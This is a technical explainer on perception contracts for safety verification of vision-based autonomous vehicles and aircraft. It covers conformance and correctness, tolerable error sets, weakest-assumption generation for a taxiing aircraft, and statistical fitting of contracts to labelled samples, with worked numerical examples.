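# Learning and refining perception contracts from labelled data

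## What a perception contract is and the two conditions it must meet

A perception contract is a specification for the part of an autonomous system that turns sensor data, usually camera images, into the few numbers its controller uses. For each true situation of the system, the contract specifies which outputs the perception part may produce. Researchers use such contracts to argue that a car, field robot, aircraft or drone stays safe even though it relies on a neural network for perception. An article in the magazine Nautilus explains the principle with a bad speedometer. A driver who knows that the reading is never off by more than 5 miles per hour can avoid speeding by keeping it 5 below the limit, without knowing how the speedometer works.

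Researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign developed the idea. *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2022) replaced the vision software of a lane-tracking car, and of a robot that drives between rows of crops, with a simple map from true positions to sets of outputs, called an "approximate abstraction of perception". *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) expressed this abstraction as a logical formula over true and estimated values and named it a "perception contract", the term later papers kept.

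### The loop and the part without a specification

Hsieh and colleagues describe a vision-based vehicle as a loop of four parts: camera, perception module, controller and dynamics. In their car, the perception module is built around LaneNet, a lane-detection network that works on an image of 512 by 256 colour pixels, or close to 400,000 numbers. The module finds the pixels of the lane markings, fits curves to them and returns two numbers: the car's distance from the centre of the lane and its angle to the lane. The controller uses these to compute a steering angle. The dynamics, meaning the physics of the vehicle, determine the car's new position, where the camera takes the next image.

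The state x is the true condition of the vehicle, which for this car means its position and heading. The ground truth is the true value of whatever perception estimates, here the real distance and angle, and it follows from the state by plain geometry. The perceived value y is the module's estimate. The environment e covers conditions outside the state that change the images, such as daylight, fog or the number of lanes on the road. Let h(x, e) stand for the perceived value that camera and module together produce in state x under environment e. One turn of the loop is then

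next state = f(x, g(h(x, e)))

where g is the controller and f the dynamics.

Engineers can write down g, f and the safety requirement. For the car, g is a standard steering formula, f is three lines of geometry, and the requirement is that the middle of the front axle stays within 2 metres of the centre line of a 4-metre-wide lane. Nobody has a comparable description of h. Hsieh and colleagues remark that a "lane" is hard to define in terms of pixel intensities. More generally, Astorga and colleagues point out that no formal statement exists of which images belong to which ground truth, so nobody can even state the theorem that the network is right. The images also depend on weather and light in ways that are hard to model. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) still lists both obstacles as the reason visual control is hard to assess.

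Size also makes verification harder. In 2022, the largest images in any comparable verification study that Hsieh and colleagues knew of were black and white and 16 by 16 pixels. In *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) judge that most realistic vision networks are currently too large to verify formally.

A perception contract relates the ground truth to the perceived value, both short lists of numbers, and does not include the image. Mitra and colleagues therefore warn against reading it as an input-output contract for the network. The network's input is the image, so a tool that verifies networks has nothing in the contract to check.

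### A car with one number

A stripped-down car lets a reader check the definitions by hand. Its state is a single number, the lane offset d in metres, positive on the left of the centre line and negative on the right. The car is safe while |d| is at most 1. At each step perception returns a perceived offset p, and the controller steers back by half of it:

d' = d − 0.5 × p

With perfect perception, p equals d, so the offset halves at every step and the car never leaves the safe zone. But if the car is at d = 0.8 and the module mistakes a shadow for a lane marking and returns p = −1, the next offset is 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, so a single bad estimate moves the car out of the safe zone.

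### Conformance and correctness

A perception contract M assigns to each state x a set M(x) of perceived values. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, who extended the method to aircraft landing and drone racing, define it relative to a set X of states, a set of starting states within X, a range E of environments and a safety requirement R, which is the set of states that count as safe. M has to meet two conditions:

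- Conformance: for every state x in X and every environment e in E, the real output h(x, e) lies in M(x).
- Correctness: when M replaces the real module, so that the controller may receive any value in M(x), the system stays in R from every starting state.

Conformance concerns the camera and the network, and is checked by running the real module on samples with known ground truth. Correctness concerns the controller and the dynamics, and its proof involves no images. Mitra and colleagues describe this division as an assume-guarantee strategy. To prove correctness, one can assume that the module behaves as M allows, then use methods developed over decades for verifying control systems that contain no learned parts.

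For the one-number car, let M(d) be the interval from d − 0.4 to d + 0.4. The next offset is then within 0.2 of 0.5 × d. If d is between −1 and 1, the next offset is between −0.7 and 0.7, so M is correct. M is also conformant exactly when the camera's estimate is never wrong by more than 40 centimetres at any offset up to a metre, in any light that E includes.

Enlarging the sets in a contract can only help conformance and can only hurt correctness. If the sets of M lie inside the sets of a larger map N, any module that conforms to M also conforms to N, and if N is correct, so is M. For example, suppose M(d) runs from −10 to 10 at every offset d. Almost any lane camera conforms to this contract, but it is not correct, because it allows p = 10 when the car is exactly in the centre, and the next offset is then −5. If M(d) instead contains only d, the contract is correct, but a camera that errs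 by one centimetre violates it.

Earlier and neighbouring methods sit near one end or the other. Mitra and colleagues recount a white paper of 2018 that proved input-output properties of a perception network in regions where it behaved predictably. The resulting contract certainly held, yet it did not have to be strong enough for a proof of system safety. Păsăreanu and co-workers later derived the weakest assumption about perception under which an aircraft stays safe while taxiing. As Li and colleagues point out, that derivation takes no account of the actual perception module, so the module may or may not satisfy the result. (Working out how much error a controller tolerates is a task of its own, and it supplies the outer limit for any contract.)

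The shape of the sets matters as much as their size. The 40-centimetre band has the same width everywhere, and such a uniform error bound is the simplest contract. Mitra and colleagues find that it works in fairly stationary environments but becomes too restrictive as conditions vary more. A network's errors differ from place to place, and so does the harm they do. Astorga and colleagues note that a car can tolerate a larger error in the middle of its lane than at the edge. Turnquist (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, similarly computes a separate bound for each region of the state space. Conformal prediction uses the errors on a calibration sample to set a bound that a new error stays within with a chosen probability. Turnquist reports less conservative results than earlier methods on two case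 studies.

If the real system is safe, a contract almost always exists. The smallest conforming map contains, at each x, exactly the outputs that the module can produce there under some environment in E. Hsieh and colleagues mention this map as a formal possibility with no practical use, since nobody can write it down, but it determines whether a contract exists, because if it is not correct, no larger map is. Running the loop with this map amounts to running the real system while the environment changes freely at every step. So a car that drives safely in fog and in sunshine could still lack a contract covering both, if switching between them from one moment to the next would make it leave the road.

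### Why the two conditions together suffice

Suppose M is both conformant and correct, and call the system with M in place of the module the substitute loop. At each step, the substitute loop can use any perceived value in M(x), where x is its current state. The real vehicle starts in an allowed state, so the substitute loop can start there too. If both are in the same state x after t steps, the module's output h(x, e) lies in M(x) because M is conformant. The substitute loop can therefore use the same value and move to the same next state. By induction, the real trajectory is always one of the substitute loop's possible trajectories. Because M is correct, all of the substitute loop's trajectories stay inside R, so the real one does too.

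The conclusion depends on more premises than the two conditions. The dynamics f must be able to reproduce every transition of the real system, as the theorem of Astorga and colleagues requires. The environment must stay within E, but it may change during a run because the argument applies conformance separately at each step. The perception module must also be a function of the current state and environment. This is questionable for the racing drone of Li and colleagues, whose particle filter combines the current image with earlier ones. The induction still holds if M(x) contains every output the filter can give at x, whatever the earlier images were, but samples from one flight path include only some of the possible image histories.

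Hsieh and colleagues say that conformance cannot be proved mathematically, because the sensor depends on the environment in an unknown way. Instead, they fit M to samples, measure how often the real module's output falls inside it, and state a statistical lower bound on that frequency. They warn against reading this frequency as the probability that the vehicle is safe. The induction requires conformance at every step of a drive, in the states the drive visits, and an average over samples from another distribution does not guarantee this.

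### One step from an invariant, or all the reachable sets

Li and colleagues define correctness over whole trajectories, while other papers check a single step. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026), the contract comes with a set R of safe states. Conformance must hold at every x in R, and correctness means that from every x in R, every perceived value in M(x) leads to a next state in R. Together, these conditions make R an invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves once inside. Hsieh and colleagues and Astorga and colleagues use the same one-step test. The calculation above for the one-number car with its 40-centimetre band was also this test. It showed that from the interval between −1 and 1, every allowed estimate leads back into the interval, which proves safety for a drive of any length.

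The version with reachable sets starts from the vehicle's possible initial positions. If the car starts within 0.2 of the centre, its largest possible offset grows to 0.3 after one step, 0.35 after two and 0.375 after three, and it approaches 0.4 without reaching it. Now suppose one lane marking drops out of the camera's view beyond 0.6, making the estimate worthless there, so that M(d) has to be enormous for those offsets. The one-step test on the interval from −1 to 1 then fails, but the proof with reachable sets still works because the offset stays below 0.4.

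The disagreement disappears if we choose the interval from −0.4 to 0.4 as the invariant. The band leads from this interval back into it (half of 0.4, plus 0.2, is 0.4), and conformance then matters only there. The union of all the reachable sets is always an invariant of the substitute loop, so a successful proof by reachable sets also provides a one-step proof. But the one-step test needs somebody to propose the invariant, and a poor proposal can rule out every useful contract. In an example from Astorga and colleagues, a car must move closer to the centre line at every step. Near the line even an excellent estimate may fall on the wrong side, so they relax the demand there. In the one-number car, the same demand at d = 0 allows only p = 0.

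Reachable sets need no such guess, and they suit requirements that change over time, such as the sequence of shrinking boxes that Li and colleagues' aircraft has to fly through on its way to the runway. However, software can usually compute only an over-estimate of each set, and error accumulates because each step starts from the previous over-estimate. Turnquist names this build-up as a main difficulty in combining statistical error bounds with reachability analysis.

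### The charge of circularity

Li and colleagues prove that the real system is safe if M is a contract on a set X that contains all the states the real system can reach. They also object to their own theorem that the proof is meant to bound those states, so anyone who already knew where the vehicle can go would have little use for a contract.

They answer that X can be a very crude over-estimate, from which the contract then yields a much tighter bound. This is correct, but their argument supports a stronger answer. Their written proof uses the real system's reachable states only to guarantee conformance wherever the vehicle is, and the induction has already shown that the vehicle is inside the substitute loop's reachable set at that moment. Conformance on the substitute loop's reachable sets is therefore enough, and an engineer can compute those sets from M, f and g without knowing where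 the real vehicle goes.

In practice, one chooses X, fits M on it, computes the reachable sets with M in the loop, and checks that they lie inside X. For the car that starts within 0.2 of the centre, take X to be the whole safe zone from −1 to 1. The reachable offsets stay below 0.4, well inside X, so the proof succeeds. If the data had covered only offsets up to 0.3, the second step would have reached 0.35, where there are no samples to support M. The proof would then stop, and the remedy would be to collect data further out and fit M again. The one-step version avoids the charge of circularity because R is fixed before anyone computes where the vehicle goes.

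Sampling cannot rule out an occasional camera error larger than the contract allows. Suppose the car is at d = 0.4 and the camera errs once by 0.5 in the bad direction, so that p = −0.1. The next offset is 0.45, which is outside every reachable set in the proof, so the proof no longer covers this drive. The car is still safe, and if the camera conforms again at 0.45, the next offset is at most 0.425. This recovery depends on the contract holding over the wider zone up to 1, which the proof by reachable sets does not require.

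## Working out which perception errors a controller can tolerate

The tolerable set at a true state contains every perceived value that leads the controller to a safe next state. An engineer can compute it from the controller, the dynamics and the safety requirement before collecting any camera images.

### Tolerance in the one-number car

The next offset of the one-number car is d' = d − 0.5 × p, and the car is safe while |d'| is at most 1. A perceived offset p is therefore tolerable when

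−1 ≤ d − 0.5 × p ≤ 1, which means 2d − 2 ≤ p ≤ 2d + 2.

Subtracting d gives the tolerable error p − d, which runs from d − 2 to d + 2. In the middle of the lane, the estimate can be wrong by 2 metres either way. At the left edge, where d = 1, the range is −1 to +3. An estimate 3 metres too far left makes the car steer right by 2 metres, exactly to the right edge. An estimate more than 1 metre too far right has the wrong sign, so the car steers left and leaves the lane. The shadow in the earlier example caused an error of −1.8 at d = 0.8, which is beyond the limit of −1.2.

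A contract with one error bound for the whole lane can therefore allow at most 1 metre, the tolerance at the edge, even though the controller could tolerate 2 metres in the middle.

Looking one step ahead is enough for this car because a correct estimate brings it closer to the centre from any offset. A vehicle with momentum can be inside its lane and still be certain to leave it, whatever the next estimate is, so the calculation has to start from a smaller set than the safe states. Miao and colleagues use a control invariant set, a set of safe states from which at least one control input always keeps the vehicle in the set. They also assume that an ideal controller with perfect perception keeps it there. This assumption is worth checking first, because better perception can't fix a controller that fails even when given the true value.

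### Strict and relaxed requirements

The requirement |d'| ≤ 1 allows a car to swing from one edge of the lane to the other forever. An engineer may want a stricter requirement, such as |d'| ≤ |d|, under which the car never moves further from the centre line. For a positive d, the tolerable p then lies between 0 and 4d, and the tolerable error between −d and 3d. If the car is 5 centimetres left of the centre, an estimate 6 centimetres too far right violates this requirement, although the car moves out to only 5.5 centimetres. At d = 0, only p = 0 is tolerable, so the stricter requirement rules out every useful contract even though a car at the centre is in no danger.

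The remedy is to stop asking for progress once the car is within some distance r of the centre:

|d'| ≤ max(|d|, r).

For offsets up to r, the tolerable error now runs from d − 2r to d + 2r, or 2r in either direction at the centre. Beyond r, the strict limits still apply. The tolerance is narrowest at an offset of r, where the car can tolerate an error of at most r towards the far side of the lane. With r = 0.4, a camera that never errs by more than 40 centimetres stays within these limits at every offset. The guarantee is still stronger than staying in the lane, because a car that starts within r stays within r, and one that starts further out never goes beyond its starting offset.

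Astorga and colleagues use the same relaxation for their lane-tracking car. They measure how far the car is from its desired state with V, the square root of d² + ψ², where d is the distance from the centre line in metres and ψ is the heading error in radians. They require the next V to be at most max(V, ρ), with ρ set to 0 for the strict version and 1 for the relaxed one. The car starts at most 1.2 metres off centre and 15 degrees off course, so V starts at 1.23 or less. Under either version, the car stays within 1.23 metres of the centre line, and the edge of the lane is at 2 metres. They divided the state space into 40 regions, and every sampled estimate was tolerable in 22 of them under the strict version and in 30 under the relaxed version.

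### Quantities that perception does not report

The model of the one-number car leaves out speed. Suppose the same steering moves the car further sideways in each step at a higher speed, so that d' = d − k × p, with k = 0.5 when the car is slow and k = 1 when it is fast. If d = 0.8 and p = 3, the slow car moves to −0.7 and is safe, but the fast car moves to −2.2 and is off the road. The contract mentions only the offset and its estimate, so it must exclude this pair of values at both speeds. At k = 1 the tolerable error is 1 metre either way at every offset, and the contract has to use this range for the slow car too, although the slow car could tolerate twice as much error in the middle of the lane. If the vehicle measures its speed reliably, a contract that also includes the speed could allow larger errors at low speeds.

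Astorga and colleagues give the general form. A configuration is the complete condition of vehicle and controller, including everything that perception does not estimate. The loosest assumption is the set

Γ is the set of all pairs (t, y) such that acting on the estimate y preserves the invariant in every configuration that satisfies the invariant and has ground truth t.

Any contract that preserves the invariant is a subset of Γ. In one example, a car in the rightmost of three lanes points slightly towards the middle lane. LaneNet detects only two lanes, so the car holds its heading when it should steer right. This estimate preserves the invariant at low speed but not at higher speed. A slow test drive that monitored only the car's position would pass the estimate, but a check against Γ rejects it.

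Astorga and colleagues warn that Γ may not be expressible in any logic that software can work with, since it quantifies over unboundedly many configurations and depends on non-linear dynamics. The steering formula of their car already makes the shape of Γ complicated. The steering angle is ψ + arctan(0.45 × d / v), up to a maximum angle, where ψ is the heading, d is the distance from the centre line and v is the speed. Two estimates that produce the same steering angle are equally safe, however different they are. At 2.8 metres per second, an error of 1 metre in distance near the centre line changes the steering by about 9 degrees, and a heading error of 9 degrees the other way cancels it. So at one speed the tolerable set is a long curved band in the plane of distance and heading, rather than a ball around the true values. The same distance error changes the steering by about 10 degrees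 at 2.5 metres per second and about 8.5 degrees at 3 metres per second. The tilt of the band therefore changes with speed, and Γ contains only the region that the bands for all speeds share.

Γ can be used even without a formula. A constraint solver can check whether a pair belongs to Γ by searching for a configuration in which the pair's estimate breaks the invariant. Astorga and colleagues label all their training samples this way before fitting anything.

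### Loosest relative to which invariant

Γ is the loosest assumption for one chosen invariant, but no single set is loosest for all invariants. Suppose the one-number car starts within 0.2 of the centre. One correct contract uses the tolerable set for the interval from −1 to 1. Another keeps the car between −0.5 and 0.5 by allowing p from 2d − 1 to 2d + 1 there, and it can safely allow any estimate outside that interval because the car never goes there. Merging them, so that an estimate is allowed if either contract allows it, gives a contract that fails. At d = 0.3 it allows p = −1.4, which takes the car to 1.0, where the merged contract allows any estimate, however wrong.

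The problem arises because the allowed estimates depend only on the car's current state. An assumption about whole sequences of estimates can also take into account how the car got there. A unique loosest assumption then exists, and it allows exactly the sequences that never lead to a failure.

### Generating the weakest assumption for a taxiing aircraft

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) compute that assumption automatically. They call it the weakest assumption because it demands no more of perception than safety requires. Their test case is an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet, a 24-layer network, uses a picture of the taxiway to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading. An industry partner supplied the requirements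 that the aircraft stay within 8 metres of the centre line and within 35 degrees of its direction.

The method needs a finite model, so the researchers divide the distance into three cells (left, centre and right, with borders at about 2.7 metres) and the heading into three (pointing left, straight and right, with borders at about 11.7 degrees). The controller reads one of nine possible estimates and commands the aircraft to go straight, turn left or turn right. A list of rules gives the next true cell for every command. For example, an aircraft in the right-hand cell that points right fails unless it turns left.

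Running the model first with perfect estimates produces no failure, so any later failure comes from perception.

1. It leaves out the camera and the network. The estimate may take any of the nine values at any step, however wrong.
2. It adds an error state for every violation of the requirements, and hides all events except the ones the assumption may mention, which are the true cells and the estimates.
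3. It works backwards from the error state. If the aircraft can reach the error state without a further estimate, the current state counts as an error too, because perception can no longer prevent the failure.
4. It merges states that the visible events cannot tell apart. If one of the merged states is an error, the merged state is an error.
5. It sends sequences that the controller and aircraft can never produce to a harmless extra state, so the assumption places no restriction on them.
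6. It deletes the error state and every transition into it.

The remaining machine is small and accepts exactly the sequences that keep the aircraft safe. The researchers prove that a perception system satisfies this assumption if and only if the complete system meets its requirements.

A second algorithm extracts local specifications from the same machine, one for each true cell. Each specification is a tolerable set, as in the one-number car example. In the printed result, the nine estimates fall into three groups of three, one for each command, so the size of a tolerable set depends on how many commands are safe.

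| True position and heading | Commands that avoid failure | Tolerable estimates, out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Centre, straight | all | 9 |
| Centre, pointing to one side | go straight, or turn back | 6 |
| Off centre, straight | go straight, or turn towards the centre | 6 |
| Off centre, pointing outwards | turn back | 3 |

If different histories lead to the same true cell, all the specifications for that cell apply together, which corresponds to the requirement in Γ that an estimate be safe at every hidden speed. The local specifications are therefore stronger than the assumption over sequences, as Păsăreanu and colleagues note. The specifications are also easier to use, because a tester can check them on single labelled images.

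The guarantee covers only a coarse model. When the aircraft is in the right cell and pointing right, the specification allows an estimate in the centre cell, so an aircraft 7.9 metres to the right may appear 2.7 metres to the left. The controller turns left in either case, and in the model one left turn always straightens the aircraft inside the cell. A real aircraft 10 centimetres from the edge and pointing 30 degrees outwards could roll off before the turn took effect. Păsăreanu and colleagues also tried finer grids for the distance, up to 101 cells, and kept three cells for the heading. The calculation took 82 seconds with the finest grid and less than a tenth of a second with the coarsest.

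### A monitor that never learns the true position

An aircraft in service does not know its true position, so it uses the network to estimate it. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also generate an assumption that mentions only the estimates, which software can check while the aircraft moves. On the three-by-three grid, this assumption has seven states, the same as the number of true cells that the modelled aircraft can reach. On every finer grid, the number of states is also two below the number of cells, which is consistent with one state per reachable cell. The modelled aircraft starts from a known cell and responds to each command in exactly one way, so the monitor can infer the true cell by dead reckoning from the commands that the estimates have triggered. A gust of wind or a slipping wheel would make the inferred cell wrong, and the published proof does not cover that case.

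To see how often the monitor would intervene, the researchers ran the network on 11,108 images and recorded how often it gave each estimate for each true cell. In their probabilistic model, the chance of a violation approaches certainty as the taxi run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate version of the network. The model treats a violation as an abort and doesn't cover what the aircraft should do next.

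A tolerance calculation also leaves out how often the network makes each error. The tolerable sets for the left and right sides of the taxiway are mirror images, but the network recognises an aircraft pointing left 96 per cent of the time and one pointing right only 52 per cent. In the two most dangerous cells, multiplying the printed frequencies for position and heading, as the model does, gives a chance of an intolerable estimate of about 3 per cent for an aircraft in the left cell pointing left and about 26 per cent for one in the right cell pointing right.

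### Searching for the tolerance of a landing system

The full flight dynamics of an aircraft are much harder to put on a small grid. In *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System*, Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues (2023) instead estimated a landing controller's tolerance experimentally, by simulating the last 800 metres of a small twin-engined aircraft's approach to Ann Arbor airport. They set limits on the aircraft's forward, sideways and vertical speed, its distance from the centre line and its height.

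They first gave the controller the true values from the simulator and added noise to one quantity at a time. A search tool called Breach looked for a noise sequence that broke a requirement, and they raised the noise bound until it found one. They compared the bounds with the vision system's errors only after this search.

| Quantity | Tolerable noise | Mean error of the vision system |
|---|---|---|
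| Distance to the runway | 15% of the distance | 4.4 m |
| Sideways position | 6.5 m | 0.28 m |
| Height | 16% of the height above touchdown | 0.69 m |
| Pitch | 6° | 0.06° |
| Roll | 2° | 0.07° |
| Yaw | 2.5° | 0.04° |

They report that every error stayed within its bound and that landings with vision in the loop, starting on the correct glide path, met all requirements. Comparing the bounds with a mean error can mislead, because some of the bounds shrink during the approach. At 20 metres from the runway, a bound of 15 per cent of the distance is 3 metres, which is less than the mean error over the whole approach.

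The bounds are looser than true tolerable sets because Breach tried only five samples per bound and because errors that are harmless one at a time can add up. A bound that survived the sampling may still contain noise that breaks a requirement, and in the lane car, errors would add up if distance and heading were both wrong in the same direction. The bounds also depend on where the aircraft is. When the researchers started the approach away from the glide path, the controller using true values could handle sideways deviations from −6 to 7 metres. With the vision system this range shrank to between −4 and 6 metres, although the vision errors had been within the bounds on the glide path. In some failures the aircraft swung so much that the runway left the image, which adding noise to true values cannot reproduce.

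The calculated tolerance depends on the requirements as much as on the search. Noise in the sideways position broke the limit on sideways speed, 1.5 metres per second, before any other requirement. The limit on distance from the centre line hardly mattered, since by the formula in the paper it still allows about 106 metres at the start of the runway. Requirements can also be too strict. Shoouri and colleagues compared their requirements with records of two real flights, and both flights broke the limit on forward speed. A tolerance calculated from that limit would be narrower than pilots need.

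### Tolerance first or data first

A tolerance depends on the controller and stays valid when someone replaces the camera or retrains the network. A developer can give it as a requirement to the team that builds the network. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that their industry partner uses the local specifications to work out such requirements. However, the weakest assumption does not depend on the actual network, so it could not have shown that TaxiNet does worse when the aircraft points right.

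The opposite order is to measure the errors first and then verify or design a controller against them. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses its error bounds for each region to verify a known vehicle with a fixed controller. Such a bound depends on the camera and the network, so it still holds after a change of controller but no longer applies to a new network. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) relies on the bound holding for a new controller. It takes a known bound on the estimation error, which may vary with the state, and designs the controller to tolerate errors within it.

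Most of the recent extensions also start from a description of the error. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) comes closest to the tolerance question for continuous-time systems. It takes a fixed controller and a given range of perception errors, and checks whether the system stays safe from a given starting state when the error varies over time in the worst possible way. Repeating this with larger and larger ranges would give a tolerance for the whole system, though a single range for all states would miss the lopsidedness at the lane edge. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) still uses a grid, and bounds the probability of failure while conditions change unpredictably. It lists the inaccuracy from discretising the state as a problem for future work.

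*Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) points out that a safety margin applied at a single moment may become too small a few steps later, because the estimation error changes as new measurements arrive. A tolerable set avoids this problem because it applies at every step and permits any sequence of errors inside it. For the same reason, it makes no extra allowance for a camera whose errors follow a harmless pattern.

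Engineers can screen sampled estimates by computing the tolerable set Γ first. If an estimate falls outside Γ, no contract for that invariant can include it, and the engineer has to change the controller, relax the invariant or exclude the conditions that produced the image. But Γ is a poor choice of contract even when it contains every sample, because using it as one proves only the requirement it was computed from. For example, a car that starts within 0.2 of the centre never gets further out than 0.4 if the contract is the 40-centimetre band, but it could be anywhere in the lane after one step if the contract is the tolerable set for |d'| ≤ 1.

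## Fitting a set of possible perception outputs to labelled samples

A contract that proves more than the bare requirement has to reflect the errors the perception module makes. Engineers learn these errors from labelled samples, each consisting of a true state, an environment and the value the module returned there. LearnContract, the fitting procedure of Li and colleagues, turns these samples into a map M that assigns each state x a ball M(x) with centre c(x) and radius r(x). For a module that returns a single number, the ball is an interval.

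The user chooses a target conformance, a margin ε and a small probability δ that the sample looks better than the module is. The procedure then has six steps:

1. Compute the sample size n from ε and δ.
2. Draw n pairs of state and environment from a chosen distribution.
3. Run the real perception module on every pair.
4. Fit the centre c by ordinary regression of the perceived values on the true states.
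5. Compute the residuals, meaning the distance of each perceived value from the fitted centre.
6. Fit the radius r by quantile regression on the residuals, with the target conformance plus ε as the quantile.

The environment appears in the second step but not in the fitted set, because c and r depend only on the state. If the module returns one value in sunshine and another at dusk for the same state, the radius has to be large enough for the set to include both.

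Fitting the centre helps when a module has a regular bias. Suppose a lane camera returns 1.5 × d for a true offset d, give or take 10 centimetres. At an offset of 1 metre, an interval centred on the true value needs a radius of 0.6 metres and runs from 0.4 to 1.6 metres. Regression gives a factor of 1.5, and the interval around the fitted centre runs only from 1.4 to 1.6 metres.

### Why the quantile loss gives the chosen share

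Let s be the size of a residual and q the share of residuals that the radius should cover. Quantile regression chooses the function r that minimises the sum, over all samples, of

(1 − q) × (r(x) − s) if s is smaller than r(x), and q × (s − r(x)) otherwise.

With q = 0.9, each metre of radius beyond the residual adds 0.1 to the loss, and each metre short of it adds 0.9. If a share F of the residuals lies below the radius, raising the radius by a tiny amount h increases the average loss by F × (1 − q) × h for the residuals already covered and reduces it by (1 − F) × q × h for the others. The net change is (F − q) × h, so raising the radius reduces the average loss when F is below q, and lowering the radius reduces it when F is above q.

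For example, suppose the ten residuals are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0 metres. The total loss is 0.55 at a radius of 0.8 metres, 0.45 at any radius from 0.9 to 1.0 metres, and 0.55 at 1.1 metres. The smallest radius that minimises the loss, 0.9 metres, covers nine of the ten residuals.

If the radius varies with the state, the same argument applies to the constant term in r, so the covered share of the whole sample is still q. This does not determine where in the state space the uncovered tenth lies.

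### How many samples

Let p be the true conformance, the probability that M(x) contains the output for a newly drawn pair of state and environment, and let p̂ be the share in the sample. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of n independent values between 0 and 1 strays from its expectation. Here it gives

probability that p̂ exceeds p by ε or more ≤ e^(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and taking logarithms gives the sample size:

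n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = 1 per cent and δ = 0.1 per cent, this is 6.908 / 0.0002, or about 34,500 samples. Li and colleagues used these values for their landing aircraft and rounded up to 40,000. They wanted a true conformance of 90 per cent, so the fit had to reach 91 per cent in the sample. Their racing drone's perception was much less reliable, and they settled for 70 per cent with ε = 2 per cent and δ = 1 per cent, which takes about 5,760 samples. (The inequality assumes that nobody used the samples to choose M, whereas LearnContract fits M to them.)

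Halving ε quadruples the number of samples needed. Cutting δ to a tenth adds only about 11,500 samples at ε = 1 per cent. High targets need many samples because ε can be no larger than the gap between the target and 100 per cent. For a target of 99.9 per cent, ε can be at most 0.1 per cent, which takes 3.45 million samples at δ = 0.1 per cent.

The number of samples the formula requires does not depend on the number of state variables. An aircraft with six needs no more than a car with one, because the formula concerns only a single share, averaged over everything sampled. Learning how the errors vary over six dimensions may take far more data, and the formula does not show whether there is enough.

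When the data set already exists, n is fixed and the formula works in reverse:

ε = √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

With 1,000 labelled road images and δ = 1 per cent, ε is 4.8 per cent, so the contract has to cover 94.8 per cent of the sample to support a claim of 90 per cent coverage. With fewer than 231 images, ε is more than 10 per cent, and even a contract that covers the whole sample cannot support that claim.

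Li and colleagues tried this variant on 80,000 landing samples, with a target of 85 per cent and δ = 0.1 per cent. They then narrowed the range of light conditions twice, dropping the samples from the excluded conditions, which left 71,215 and then 62,638. The margin grows only from 0.66 to 0.74 percentage points as the sample shrinks, so they required 85.8 per cent in the sample for all three fits. The fits reached 85.9, 87.5 and 89.1 per cent. An exact quantile fit would have stayed close to 85.8 per cent, so the later contracts were probably somewhat looser than necessary.

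### One radius for the lane, or one that grows towards the edge

Suppose the camera of the one-number car makes errors of up to 0.2 + |d| metres, which is 0.2 metres at the centre of the lane and 1.2 metres at the edge. The controller tolerates errors of up to 2 − |d| metres in the dangerous direction, where the car appears further from the edge than it is.

A constant radius must be at least 1.2 to contain every observed error. The one-step safety check then requires 1.2 ≤ 2 − |d|, so it passes only up to |d| = 0.8. A radius of 0.2 + |d| also contains every observed error, and it passes up to |d| = 0.9.

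Neither contract proves that the car stays in its lane indefinitely, and no conforming contract could. This is because, with the worst error, the camera returns −0.2 at any offset on the left side, and the car moves 10 centimetres further out at every step. If the car starts within 0.2 of the centre, the contract with the state-dependent radius proves that it stays in the lane for eight steps, compared with two for the constant radius.

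An engineer might choose a lower quantile to make the proof succeed. If the errors are spread evenly over their range and the samples evenly over the lane, a fit at 90 per cent gives the last two rows of this table.

| Fit | Radius | Average conformance | Conformance at the lane edge | Safety check fails beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, largest error | 1.2 | 100% | 100% | 0.8 |
| State-dependent, largest error | 0.2 + \|d\| | 100% | 100% | 0.9 |
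| State-dependent, 90% quantile | 0.18 + 0.9 × \|d\| | 90% | 90% | 0.96 |
| Constant, 90% quantile | 0.745 | 90% | 62% | nowhere |

The only contract that passes the check everywhere fits the camera worst at the edge. It contains every error up to an offset of about 0.55, so it can leave out more than a third of the errors at the edge and still contain 90 per cent on average. The proof succeeds because the contract leaves out the dangerous errors, but in reality one estimate in twelve at d = 1 is more than a metre too far right and steers the car out of the lane.

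Conformance at the edge can even fall to zero. Suppose a lane marking leaves the picture beyond |d| = 0.92, and the camera's error is at most 0.3 up to that point and at least 0.5 beyond it. If the samples are spread evenly, 8 per cent of them lie in the two outer strips. Fitting a constant radius by quantile regression at 90 per cent then gives 0.3 or less, so the fitted set contains none of the estimates from those strips. The safety check still passes with a margin, and the reported conformance is 90 per cent.

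The average also depends on how the samples are distributed. The landing contract of Li and colleagues contained 92.4 per cent of the samples drawn for the fit and 98.6 per cent of those from 30 simulated landings. The second figure would have been lower than the first if the simulated landings had spent more time where the contract fits badly.

### One function or one fit per cell

Fitting a separate radius in each cell of the state space makes it harder for high coverage at the centre to offset low coverage at the edge, because minimising the quantile loss then means covering the target fraction of samples within every cell. Miao and colleagues mention contracts that use an affine function on each piece of the state space, and contracts in the form of decision trees.

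A separate guarantee for each cell takes far more data. With 40 cells, ε = 1 per cent in each, and a total probability of 0.1 per cent that any cell's guarantee is wrong, each cell has to meet a δ of 0.0025 per cent. That takes about 53,000 samples per cell and 2.1 million altogether, compared with 34,500 for a single guarantee on the average. Each cell's guarantee is still an average over that cell, so an edge cell from 0.8 to 1 could meet it even if the contract often fails between 0.98 and 1.

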